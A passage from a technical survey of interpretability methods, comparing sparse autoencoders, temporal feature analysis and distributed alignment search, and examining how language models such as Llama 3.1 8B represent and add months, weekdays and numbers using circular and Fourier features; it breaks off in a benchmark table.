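*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) argues that this makes SAEs a poor fit for language. In the models it studied, up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the subspace spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Some of that overlap is automatic, because 500 vectors span a good part of a space with a few thousand dimensions. The paper also found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations grows with position in the text, so a fixed $k$ could be enough early in a document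 and too small later.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that an attention step can predict from earlier tokens and a new part that a sparse code describes. They trained it and three standard SAEs on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. For the main comparison, they used a Fourier transform over token positions to split the activations into slow and fast components with equal energy. They then scored each code against each component from 0 to 1, based on how closely the two agreed about which tokens are similar.

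| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal analysis, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Temporal analysis, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The same contrast appeared in 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events. Tokens from the same event had similar codes in the predictable part, but their SAE codes had little in common. In another story, SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word, so an "and" in one event had a similar code to an "and" in a different event.

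The codes of the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs must still contain much of the slow signal, because these SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as the temporal method did. The comparison also favors the predictable part by design, because that part has no sparsity limit and is a weighted average over earlier tokens, which tends to be smooth.

Lubana and colleagues found some independent support for this with an intervention. They gave the model random walks on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, so it had to infer from the text which words were neighbours. When they replaced a node's predictable code with another node's, the next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine nodes. Such edits did not work with any of the other codes. The success rate is modest, but it suggests that the predictable part holds something the model uses.

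Other methods also recover more of the context when they account for token order. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained a fifth of an SAE's latents to have similar values on adjacent tokens. Probes on the resulting codes were better at identifying the subject of an exam question than probes on standard SAE codes, and almost as good at identifying parts of speech.

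*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) takes a simpler approach and trains an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. If the token-specific part of the activations varies independently from token to token, averaging over 100 tokens cuts its variance by a factor of 100 and leaves a constant signal unchanged. The SAE then has to use a latent for the slow variable only once per turn instead of once per token.

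In a comparison Anthropic reported on Qwen 2.5 7B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred turn-averaged features to per-token features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with per-token features, which often name specific words in the text.

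## How does a learned subspace hold a variable in one piece?

SAE training uses no labels, so nothing in it singles out the month as a variable. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher instead names a variable and uses training to find a subspace that controls it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because a variable can be spread over many neurons.

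In the simplest example from the paper on distributed alignment search (DAS), a network with two hidden neurons has to output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mix of the two. Replacing one neuron's value with its value from another run can therefore give the wrong answer. DAS learns a rotation that undoes this mixing, here by turning the neuron values back 20 degrees, and swapping one of the resulting coordinates between runs then gives the right answer.

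### Learning from swaps

DAS needs a causal model, a small algorithm that might describe what the network does. For questions such as "What month is six months after August?", the algorithm could have three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used this causal model to study Llama 3.1 8B.

Suppose we want to find the subspace that holds the starting month. Training uses pairs of prompts, such as "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the counterfactual. If we replace April with October in the base and keep the two-month offset, the causal model's answer is December. Training looks for a subspace where swapping in the counterfactual's values makes the language model give the same answer.

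The subspace has $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. If $h$ is the activation on the base prompt at some layer and token, and $h'$ is the activation on the counterfactual prompt, the swap is

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + R\,(R^{\top}h' - R^{\top}h).$$

Here $R^{\top}h$ lists the $k$ coordinates of $h$ within the subspace, and the swap replaces them with those of $h'$. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability of "December". It is 4.6 if the probability is 1% and 0.1 if it is 90%. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ over thousands of pairs to lower this loss, while the model's weights stay frozen.

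To see how the loss shapes $R$, suppose the activation holds the starting month on a flat circle, with January at 0 degrees. April then has the coordinates $(0, 1)$ and October $(0, -1)$. If $k = 1$ and $R$ points along the cosine axis, both months have a coordinate of zero, so the swap does nothing and the model still answers "June". If $R$ points along the sine axis, the swap turns April into October but fails for other pairs. Giving April the sine of January, for example, produces $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. With $k = 2$, $R$ can span the whole plane, and the swap works for every pair.

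For each task, Feucht and colleagues sampled 4,096 pairs from prompts that Llama answers correctly and kept 512 of the pairs for testing. They trained a separate subspace for every variable, layer and value of $k$.

### No price per coordinate

The DAS loss depends only on the model's answer. It does not penalize the number of nonzero coordinates or their size, so a month that needs both coordinates of the circle is penalized no more than a month that needs one. In the SAE dictionary with four latents, Monday had an L1 of 1 and Tuesday an L1 of 1.41, and such differences make extra latents worthwhile.

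The choice of axes within the subspace doesn't matter either. If a matrix $Q$ rotates the $k$ coordinates among themselves, then

$$(RQ)(RQ)^{\top} = R\,QQ^{\top}R^{\top} = RR^{\top},$$

so $R$ and $RQ$ produce exactly the same swap. The loss is therefore the same however the circle is turned. Coordinates can also be negative, so two are enough for a full circle, whereas ReLU latents need at least three. And because every swap exchanges all $k$ coordinates, the same directions serve all twelve months.

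Extra directions in the subspace are harmless only if they hold no other information that affects the answer. If the subspace also contains the number of months to add, the swap copies that number too, and the model answers "April", as it would on the counterfactual prompt.

A drawback of the freedom to rotate is that the individual columns of $R$ have no meaning. DAS finds the subspace, but a researcher still has to work out what shape the variable takes inside it.

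DAS can also find a single subspace for information that the model stores as separate variables. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that seemed to encode whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation, learned inside that subspace, found a part that encoded only the identity of one word, with an IIA of 98%. The subspace mostly stored the two words separately, rather than the relation between them.

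They ran the same test on a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The subspace for "the first pair is equal" contained no separate part for the first object, as the IIA was only 51%, about chance. Calling an encoding of months a single unit requires a test like this or a measure such as the separability index, because the whole subspace can have a high IIA whether or not it splits into separate parts.

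### Learning the size as well

In DAS the researcher sets $k$ by hand and has to retrain for each value. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS. Here $R$ is a rotation of the whole activation space, and the swap exchanges each coordinate $i$ to a degree $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; R\big[(1-m)\circ R^{\top}h + m\circ R^{\top}h'\big], \qquad m_i \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right).$$

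The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The formula for $m_i$ is for a single variable whose subspace starts at the first coordinate. If the boundary $b$ is 8.5 and $\beta = 1$, the swap exchanges 97% of coordinate 5 and 3% of coordinate 12. These percentages change smoothly with $b$, which lets gradient descent learn $b$ along with $R$. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, which sharpens the mask, and at the end the researchers round every $m_i$ to 0 or 1. The number of ones is $k$.

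Wu and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds. They tested a causal model with two true-or-false variables, one for each bound. The best IIA was 86%, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy of 85%. Successful runs used roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions (5% to 10%) for each variable. A true-or-false variable needs only one dimension in principle, so the size of the learned subspace is a poor guide to how many dimensions a variable has.

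Even an explicit penalty on the number of dimensions in the subspace would not bring back the splitting, because rotating the axes does not change that number.

### How many dimensions do months need?

Feucht and colleagues used ordinary DAS and tried every $k$ from 1 to 8, extending the range to 16 for hours and addition, where the smaller subspaces had not reached an IIA of 90%. The table gives the best results on the test pairs at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. They measured the first two variables just before that layer's MLP and the answer just after it.

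| Task | Starting value | Amount added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% ($k=8$) | 97.5% ($k=8$) | 85.2% ($k=8$) |
| Weekdays | 98.7% ($k=8$) | 98.5% ($k=8$) | 98.3% ($k=8$) |
| Hours | 94.0% ($k=16$) | 95.6% ($k=14$) | 94.3% ($k=16$) |
| Addition | 61.7% ($k=16$) | 63.8% ($k=15$) | 96.6% ($k=16$) |

One small subspace is enough to control each variable in the three cyclic tasks. In the addition task, the answer has a clean subspace but the two numbers being added do not. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has already partly combined the two numbers.

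Ten of the twelve best sizes are the largest that Feucht and colleagues tried, so the table partly reflects the limit of their search. The best $k$ can also be larger than necessary, because the loss doesn't penalize extra dimensions. The score of 85.2% for the months' answer might well have improved with more than eight dimensions.

We can learn little from the weekday result about how the model arranges the days. Seven points always fit in a flat space of six dimensions, so eight dimensions would be enough even if the model gave each day its own unrelated direction. The other results are more informative because their variables take more values. Twelve months could span up to 11 dimensions and 24 hours up to 23, and the sums in the addition task, which run from 2 to 200, fit in 16 dimensions.

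A better reason why two dimensions are not enough is that the loops Modell and colleagues plotted for weekdays and months bend out of the plane. A swap in two dimensions could therefore leave part of the old month's representation unchanged.

A second reason is that Llama represents more at this position than a point on a twelve-month circle. Feucht and colleagues found that it first computes an ordinary sum, such as 6 + 8 = 14 for six months after August. It represents this sum with Fourier features, which are pairs of sine and cosine coordinates that give a number's position within a repeating period. The learned subspaces overlap with the features for periods of 2, 5 and 10, and in some tasks also 20 and 50. Each period takes two coordinates, except period 2, which takes one because it only separates odd from even. The three shortest periods therefore take five coordinates and all five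 periods take nine, which is close to the sizes in the table.

### Directions the model does not normally use

A high IIA shows that intervening on a subspace can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses that subspace to compute it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the difference with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the network returns $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

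Suppose we swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines these two units. With a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, the units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. We would expect this output if the direction stored $x$. But the third unit, which normally carries $x$ to the output, hasn't changed. The output changed because the swap used the difference in the first unit to switch on the second.

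Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give something away, the model names Mary as the recipient, relying partly on whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this variable among the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each swap closed the gap between the scores of the two names. A value above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

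| What the swap exchanges | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part of its activations that the output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, the experiment used the part that the attention heads that copy the name cannot read. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but barely changed it in the residual stream.

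An MLP can have many such directions. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. The residual stream is safer because all information at a token position has to pass through it, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that every later layer ignores.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as facts about the network's geometry. They argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

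This calculation seems to misapply the test, because it leaves the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line the vector spans, so they rescale it to length 1, which gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden units makes the directions trade roles.

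The reply's practical points are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and Wu and colleagues count 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that closes nearly half the gap still matters. They also trained directions to change a fact the model gives, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower is, using a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

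This objection is weaker against the month subspaces, which lie in the residual stream and have a high IIA. But their test is easier than it sounds because it mostly recombines familiar prompts. Llama answers about 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and both the training and test pairs come from those 70. Reassuringly, Feucht and colleagues found the overlapping Fourier features without DAS, using only addition prompts.

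### Checks against chance

DAS can find some usable structure even in an untrained network if it has enough dimensions to search. Geiger and colleagues saw this once the hidden layer was far larger than the network's 16-dimensional input. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised model the size of Alpaca and got an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always predicting the most common answer. The IIA fell to 0% when they changed the prompts or used a different random model.

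The subspaces in the trained model held up much better:

- A subspace trained on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars reached an IIA of 95% on prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars.
- A subspace trained with "yes" and "no" as the answers reached 83% with "True" and "False".
- Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA from 83% to 53% at one of the best positions.

Wu and colleagues also tested two other causal models that solve the task, including one based on the midpoint between the bounds. Neither scored above 72%, so DAS does not confirm every causal model that gives the right answers.

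### Why the map has to be linear

Many encodings are curved, so a more flexible map than a rotation may fit them better. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function $\phi$, one can align practically any network with any algorithm. Here $\phi$ transforms the activation, the swap takes place in the new coordinates, and $\phi^{-1}$ maps the result back. The proof's main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

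$\phi$ can then work roughly like a lookup table. Because the activation identifies the input, $\phi$ can compute the algorithm's variables and put them in separate coordinates. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can send each new combination to an activation that happens to produce the required answer. In an experiment on the Mary and John task, such maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

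Restricting DAS to flat subspaces avoids this problem and still allows curved encodings, because a flat subspace can contain an entire circle or winding curve. But the restriction rules out encodings by magnitude, like those Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. DAS results therefore depend on the assumption that the model stores the variable in a flat subspace.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map to allow. A reasonable precaution is to try the same kind of map on an untrained network. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is weak evidence of what that model has learned.

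### Only variables that someone has named

DAS can only test variables that a researcher has thought of, whereas an SAE can find latents that nobody was looking for, as happened with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a failed DAS search doesn't prove that a model lacks causal structure.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a partial remedy that uses failed swaps as evidence. They link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They tried this on a GPT-2 small model they had fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C" from three true-or-false conditions. Using DAS to look for the final answer, they got an IIA of 78% at one position in layer 7.

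The inputs at that position fell into two groups. Swaps worked within each group but mostly failed between them. "A and B" was false for every input in one group and true for every input in the other, so Li and colleagues added it to the causal model as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on that variable revealed A. The search still has to start from a named variable, and someone has to recognise what distinguishes the groups, which is much easier with three true-or-false conditions than with ordinary text.

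## Does the model compute with the whole circle?

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays and months in circles, but it can't do arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations, and 144 similar prompts about months. GPT-2 got 8 of the weekday prompts and 10 of the month prompts right, about as many as guessing would. A circle in a plot of activations is therefore weak evidence that a model computes with it.

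Larger models do better. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both failed at the same kind of problem when it was written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers on months, 18 were off by one month. Both models have circles at the token for the starting day or month, so Engels and colleagues could test whether the circles affect the answers.

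### Setting the day by hand

They first reduced the activations at that token to their five leading principal components, using a matrix $W$. They then fitted a linear probe $P$, which they call a circular probe, to map these five numbers as closely as possible to the day's position on a circle of radius 1. To turn Monday into Thursday, they ran the map backwards from Thursday's ideal position:

$$x' = \bar{x} + W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\text{Thursday}) - P\,W\bar{x}\big).$$

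Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts, and $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which maps two coordinates back to five. Everything outside the plane of the circle takes its average value. This intervention is stricter than an interchange intervention because it also erases any other information about the day that later layers might use.

In the early layers of both models, setting the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with the one for Thursday, especially on the weekday prompts. This usually worked better than swapping the five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the swap left the rest of Monday's activation in place. All these interventions lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

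The results are average changes in the scores of the old and new answers, so they don't show how often the model gave the new answer. Also, with only seven days, the probe can fit a circle fairly well even if the days aren't arranged in one. If the days lay in arbitrary positions and all five components helped to tell them apart, a linear map could still reproduce 5/6 of the variance of a perfect circle on average, compared with 5/11 for months. This is less of a concern because the circles are visible without a probe in the top two components at many layers.

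Engels and colleagues then tested positions that no real day occupies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they set the point to each of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, from 0 to 2, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. The highest-ranked day depended on the angle. This is good evidence that Mistral uses both dimensions, because the days would form parallel bands across the plane if later layers used only one coordinate. But seven separate detectors, one for each day, would divide the plane in the same way, so the result isn't evidence that Mistral treats the angle as continuous.

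The test with phrases such as "very early on Monday" doesn't settle that either, because Engels and colleagues plotted the activations from layer 30 of Mistral's 32 layers but didn't intervene on them.

### A clock, perhaps

These interventions show that later layers can get the starting day from its position on the circle. They don't show how the model adds two days to it. One possibility is that it rotates the circle. If the starting day has angle $a$ and the duration corresponds to a rotation by $b$, the answer's coordinates are

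$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b, \qquad \sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b.$$

Both formulas use both coordinates of the starting day, so an algorithm that computes them needs the whole circle. Researchers had already found this kind of algorithm in small transformers trained only on modular addition, where it is known as the "clock" algorithm.

Engels and colleagues suspected something similar in Mistral. They found a second circle, for the answer, at the last token around layer 25. The leading principal components did not show it, so they first had to subtract everything that a regression could explain using the starting day alone or the duration alone. But this shows only that the model ends up with a circle for the answer. The model could have found the answer in some other way.

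### How models add ordinary numbers

For plain addition, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that models use slowly varying Fourier features to estimate the size of a sum and rapidly varying ones to determine details such as whether it is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied problems with numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of a straight line and four pairs of waves:

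$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

With a single period, this shape is a helix, because the number moves around a circle while rising along the line. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one of the two numbers with this nine-term fit and measured how much the score of the matching answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

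The helix doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number. On multiplication by 1.5, for example, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65.

At the last token, a helix for the sum $a+b$ described GPT-J's activations well, and in some layers it worked better than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, but they couldn't find the products of sines and cosines inside the model. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two.

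### Six plus August

Several experiments by Feucht and colleagues are the basis for the claim that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by first computing an ordinary sum. Their DAS results suggest that the model combines the starting month and the number of months at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18. If it did this by rotating a circle of months, the circle for the answer should appear there. Using circular probes, they found the circle of starting months at the month's own token throughout the model, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

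This alone is weak evidence against rotation. The probes searched only the five leading principal components, and the answer's circle in Mistral was also hidden until Engels and colleagues removed the effects of the inputs.

Swaps between tasks are much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the activation at the last token of "6+8=" and copied part of it, at the same layer, into an unrelated question about months. They copied only the part in the combined DAS subspaces for the two tasks' answers. If the model holds the month's answer as an ordinary sum at this point, it should now treat 14 as a month and answer "February". It did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without an intervention. Swaps from addition into weekdays and hours also worked at least 40% of the time.

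The reverse swap is more informative. Copying the activation from "six months after August" into an addition problem should make the model answer "14". More than 60% of these swaps produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100. The extra 100 may appear because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the swap leaves it undefined. None of the swaps produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 also gave different numbers, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The swapped activation must therefore hold more than a position on that circle.

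This account also helps explain some of the model's wrong answers. Llama often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", but swapping activations from these prompts into addition prompts produced the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Feucht and colleagues had to assume that Monday counts as 5 to explain the swaps, but their steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

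### Does crossing New Year matter?

Rotation should be as easy from November as from January, because a circle has no starting point. But Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the month's number plus the number of months added was at most 12, and only 55% correctly when the sum was larger. Feucht and colleagues infer that the model still encodes, in some form, which month comes first.

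This pattern did not appear in the experiment by Engels and colleagues, where 78 of the 144 month prompts crossed the end of the year and Llama 3 8B answered 77 of those correctly. Some of the difference comes from the longer durations in Feucht and colleagues' prompts, which go up to 24 months. But even for durations up to 12 months, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only about two thirds of the prompts that crossed the end of the year. The two studies also used different prompts and slightly different models, and Engels and colleagues considered only valid months when they picked the model's answer. The errors are therefore some evidence about how the model converts 14 into February under one particular prompt, but poor evidence about how it does the addition.

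### Steering with borrowed circles

Feucht and colleagues found the sum's Fourier features with probes trained only on addition prompts. Of all periods up to 150, they focused on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which gave strong signals. When applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the same probes revealed circles with periods of 5 and 10 and a split between odd and even sums. These periods did not come from the 12 months or 24 hours of the original tasks.

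They then used the probes to change the sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. To change it to 6, they set the coordinates in each plane to

$$\alpha\, r_T\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 6}{T}, \qquad \alpha\, r_T\sin\frac{2\pi\cdot 6}{T},$$

where $r_T$ is the original distance from the centre of the circle with period $T$. The expected answer is then "June" instead of "July". Averaged over prompts, most of the probability moved to the intended answers, but only with $\alpha = 10$, which makes the circles ten times their natural size. Individual prompts varied a lot. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January".

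The swaps between tasks didn't need this enlargement. This is probably because the learned subspaces hold something about the sum that the probes miss, or because the probe directions don't quite match those that later layers read. Goodfire, the interpretability company that took part in the study, calls the circles "real computational objects" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), but concedes in a footnote that the enlargement makes its account incomplete.

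### Twenty-eight neurons

The best evidence that Llama shares one adding mechanism across tasks comes from individual neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, that write largely into the subspace for the answer to an addition problem. They then switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off |
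|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months, up to 12 months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The 28 neurons in layer 18 matter for every task, while the layer's other neurons hardly matter for weekdays and months. But accuracy stays well above chance without the 28, so other layers must contribute too.

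Each neuron's activation rises and falls with one of the six periods, and the neuron writes to the plane with the same period. Switching off only the two neurons that handle parity moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from June to May and July. A circle of period 100 separates neighbouring numbers by only 3.6 degrees, so it makes sense that a model would also represent whether a number is odd or even.

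On the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons also combine the two inputs in an interpretable way. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, and in these neurons one reading responds to the starting hour and the other to the number of hours to add. For example, in one neuron with period 5, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Both conditions hold for "six hours after 15:00", whose sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The outputs of the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector that points roughly at the right remainder.

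This is close to the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, but Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons compute exactly the products in the clock formula. On addition prompts, none of the 28 neurons separated the two inputs as cleanly.

### Training towards a chosen shape

If Llama adds with circles of this kind, making them more regular might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B without any loss on its answers. They trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, using only the positions of activations in planes with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The planes held the starting month and the number of months to add, at the last token in layer 18. The loss was

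$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\frac{\|\hat\mu_v-\mu_v\|_2^2}{r_0^2} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\right)^2.$$

The first term pulls the average activation $\hat\mu_v$ for each value $v$ towards its ideal position $\mu_v$ on the circle. It is scaled by $r_0^2$, the spread of these averages in the original model. The second term controls how widely activations scatter around the averages, using the ratio of the new scatter $\sigma$ to the original scatter $\sigma_0$. Training used sums up to 24, and testing used sums up to 96. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for a LoRA trained on the correct answers in the usual way.

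Training on the answers also improved the fit to ideal circles. For the sum, $R^2$ rose by 0.23 on average for circles with the base-10 periods, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. The training loss had no term for circles, so this supports the claim that base-10 periods matter for months.

The sharper circles don't explain the improvement, however. When Todd and colleagues copied the positions in the trained planes from either fine-tuned model back into the original one, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, possibly because these planes hold the two inputs, which the model has largely finished using by the end of layer 18. Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the gain, so training on the planes also changed other things that the model needed.

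It is also unsurprising that the method can match ordinary training without seeing any answers, because the loss uses the correct starting month and number of months for every training prompt, and these two values determine the answer.

Their second task was to predict line breaks, where the character count lies on a curve much like a helix. Removing the curve's three leading components in layer 5 made the predictions much worse, while removing three random directions had little effect, so Llama does use the curve. Training towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But a more regular curve doesn't guarantee better predictions. Ordinary training reduced the error to 4.6 characters, although the model's curve was then much less regular, with an $R^2$ of 0.73 against the ideal helix instead of 0.93.

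### Which circles are the units?

Engels and colleagues describe the circles of weekdays and months as the fundamental unit of computation in their tasks, but their interventions support a narrower claim, that the starting day or month reaches later layers through the plane of the circle. They changed the day or month at its own token, mostly before layer 15, which doesn't show whether the model also adds on the circle. Feucht and colleagues intervened at the last token, around layer 18, where Llama 3.1 8B does the addition. The two sets of results are compatible if the model reads August from its position on the circle, converts it to 8, adds 6, and later places the result on a circle again. The circle for the answer in Mistral, around layer 25, fits the last step.

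On this account, the model uses the circle of twelve months to represent its inputs and outputs, and does the addition elsewhere. The addition still uses multidimensional features, but their periods come from decimal numbers instead of the calendar. The sum 14, for example, has an angle on each of several circles, and a single direction through one of those circles can't identify the angle.

Each of these units also encodes only part of the number. For numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 100, knowing whether a number is odd doesn't help predict its remainder after division by five. The parity line and the circle of period 5 are therefore separable from each other under Engels and colleagues' definition, though the circle itself can't be separated further. The circle of period 10 repeats information from both, so the whole set doesn't divide cleanly into independent parts. Still, the 28 neurons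 group by period, which suggests that the model treats each period separately.

Nobody has yet shown that Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B adds months in this way. Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that move forward in time, and they didn't study how Llama turns 14 into February. A circle of twelve months would be most useful at that step, because the model has to discard a full year.

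## Do learned subspaces beat sparse latents because of the splitting?

On *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, subspaces learned with DAS control most variables better than SAE latents do. Splitting is a plausible cause, because swapping a split variable requires finding all of its pieces. But the two methods also differ in how they use labels and in how much of the activation they preserve, so the scores alone don't show whether splitting causes the gap.

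### The benchmark and its scores

The benchmark tests whether a method can isolate a named variable inside Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B or GPT-2 small. It has SAE results only for Llama and Gemma. One variable is answer order, the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Some of the questions are trivial, asking about colours stated in the prompt, and others are school science questions from the ARC dataset.

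Suppose the base question labels its four options A to D, while the other question labels its options Q to T and has the right answer in second place. The model should answer "B" if a swap transfers only the position, and "R" if it transfers the letter.

RAVEL, another part of the benchmark, consists of prompts about cities, and its variables are the city's continent, country and language. In the continent test, half of the base prompts are about the city's continent, and their answers should change after the swap. The other half are about something else, and their answers should stay the same. A swap that does nothing therefore gives the correct result about half of the time.

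The last variable is the carry in two-digit addition. Adding 30 and 47 produces no carry, so swapping that value into the computation of 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

DAS learns a subspace from pairs of such prompts. SAE latents, principal components and neurons (here the individual entries of the residual stream) exist before anyone chooses a variable to look for, so Mueller and colleagues train a mask to select among them. The mask gives each latent a weight that sets how much of it is swapped. As in Boundless DAS, the weights start between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes each one towards 0 or 1. The loss is the same as in DAS and has no penalty on the number of latents selected.

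The table shows the mean IIA over all layers in percent, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Answer order, colours (Gemma) | Answer order, ARC (Llama) | Continent (Gemma) | Carry (Gemma) | Carry (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 75 (85) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
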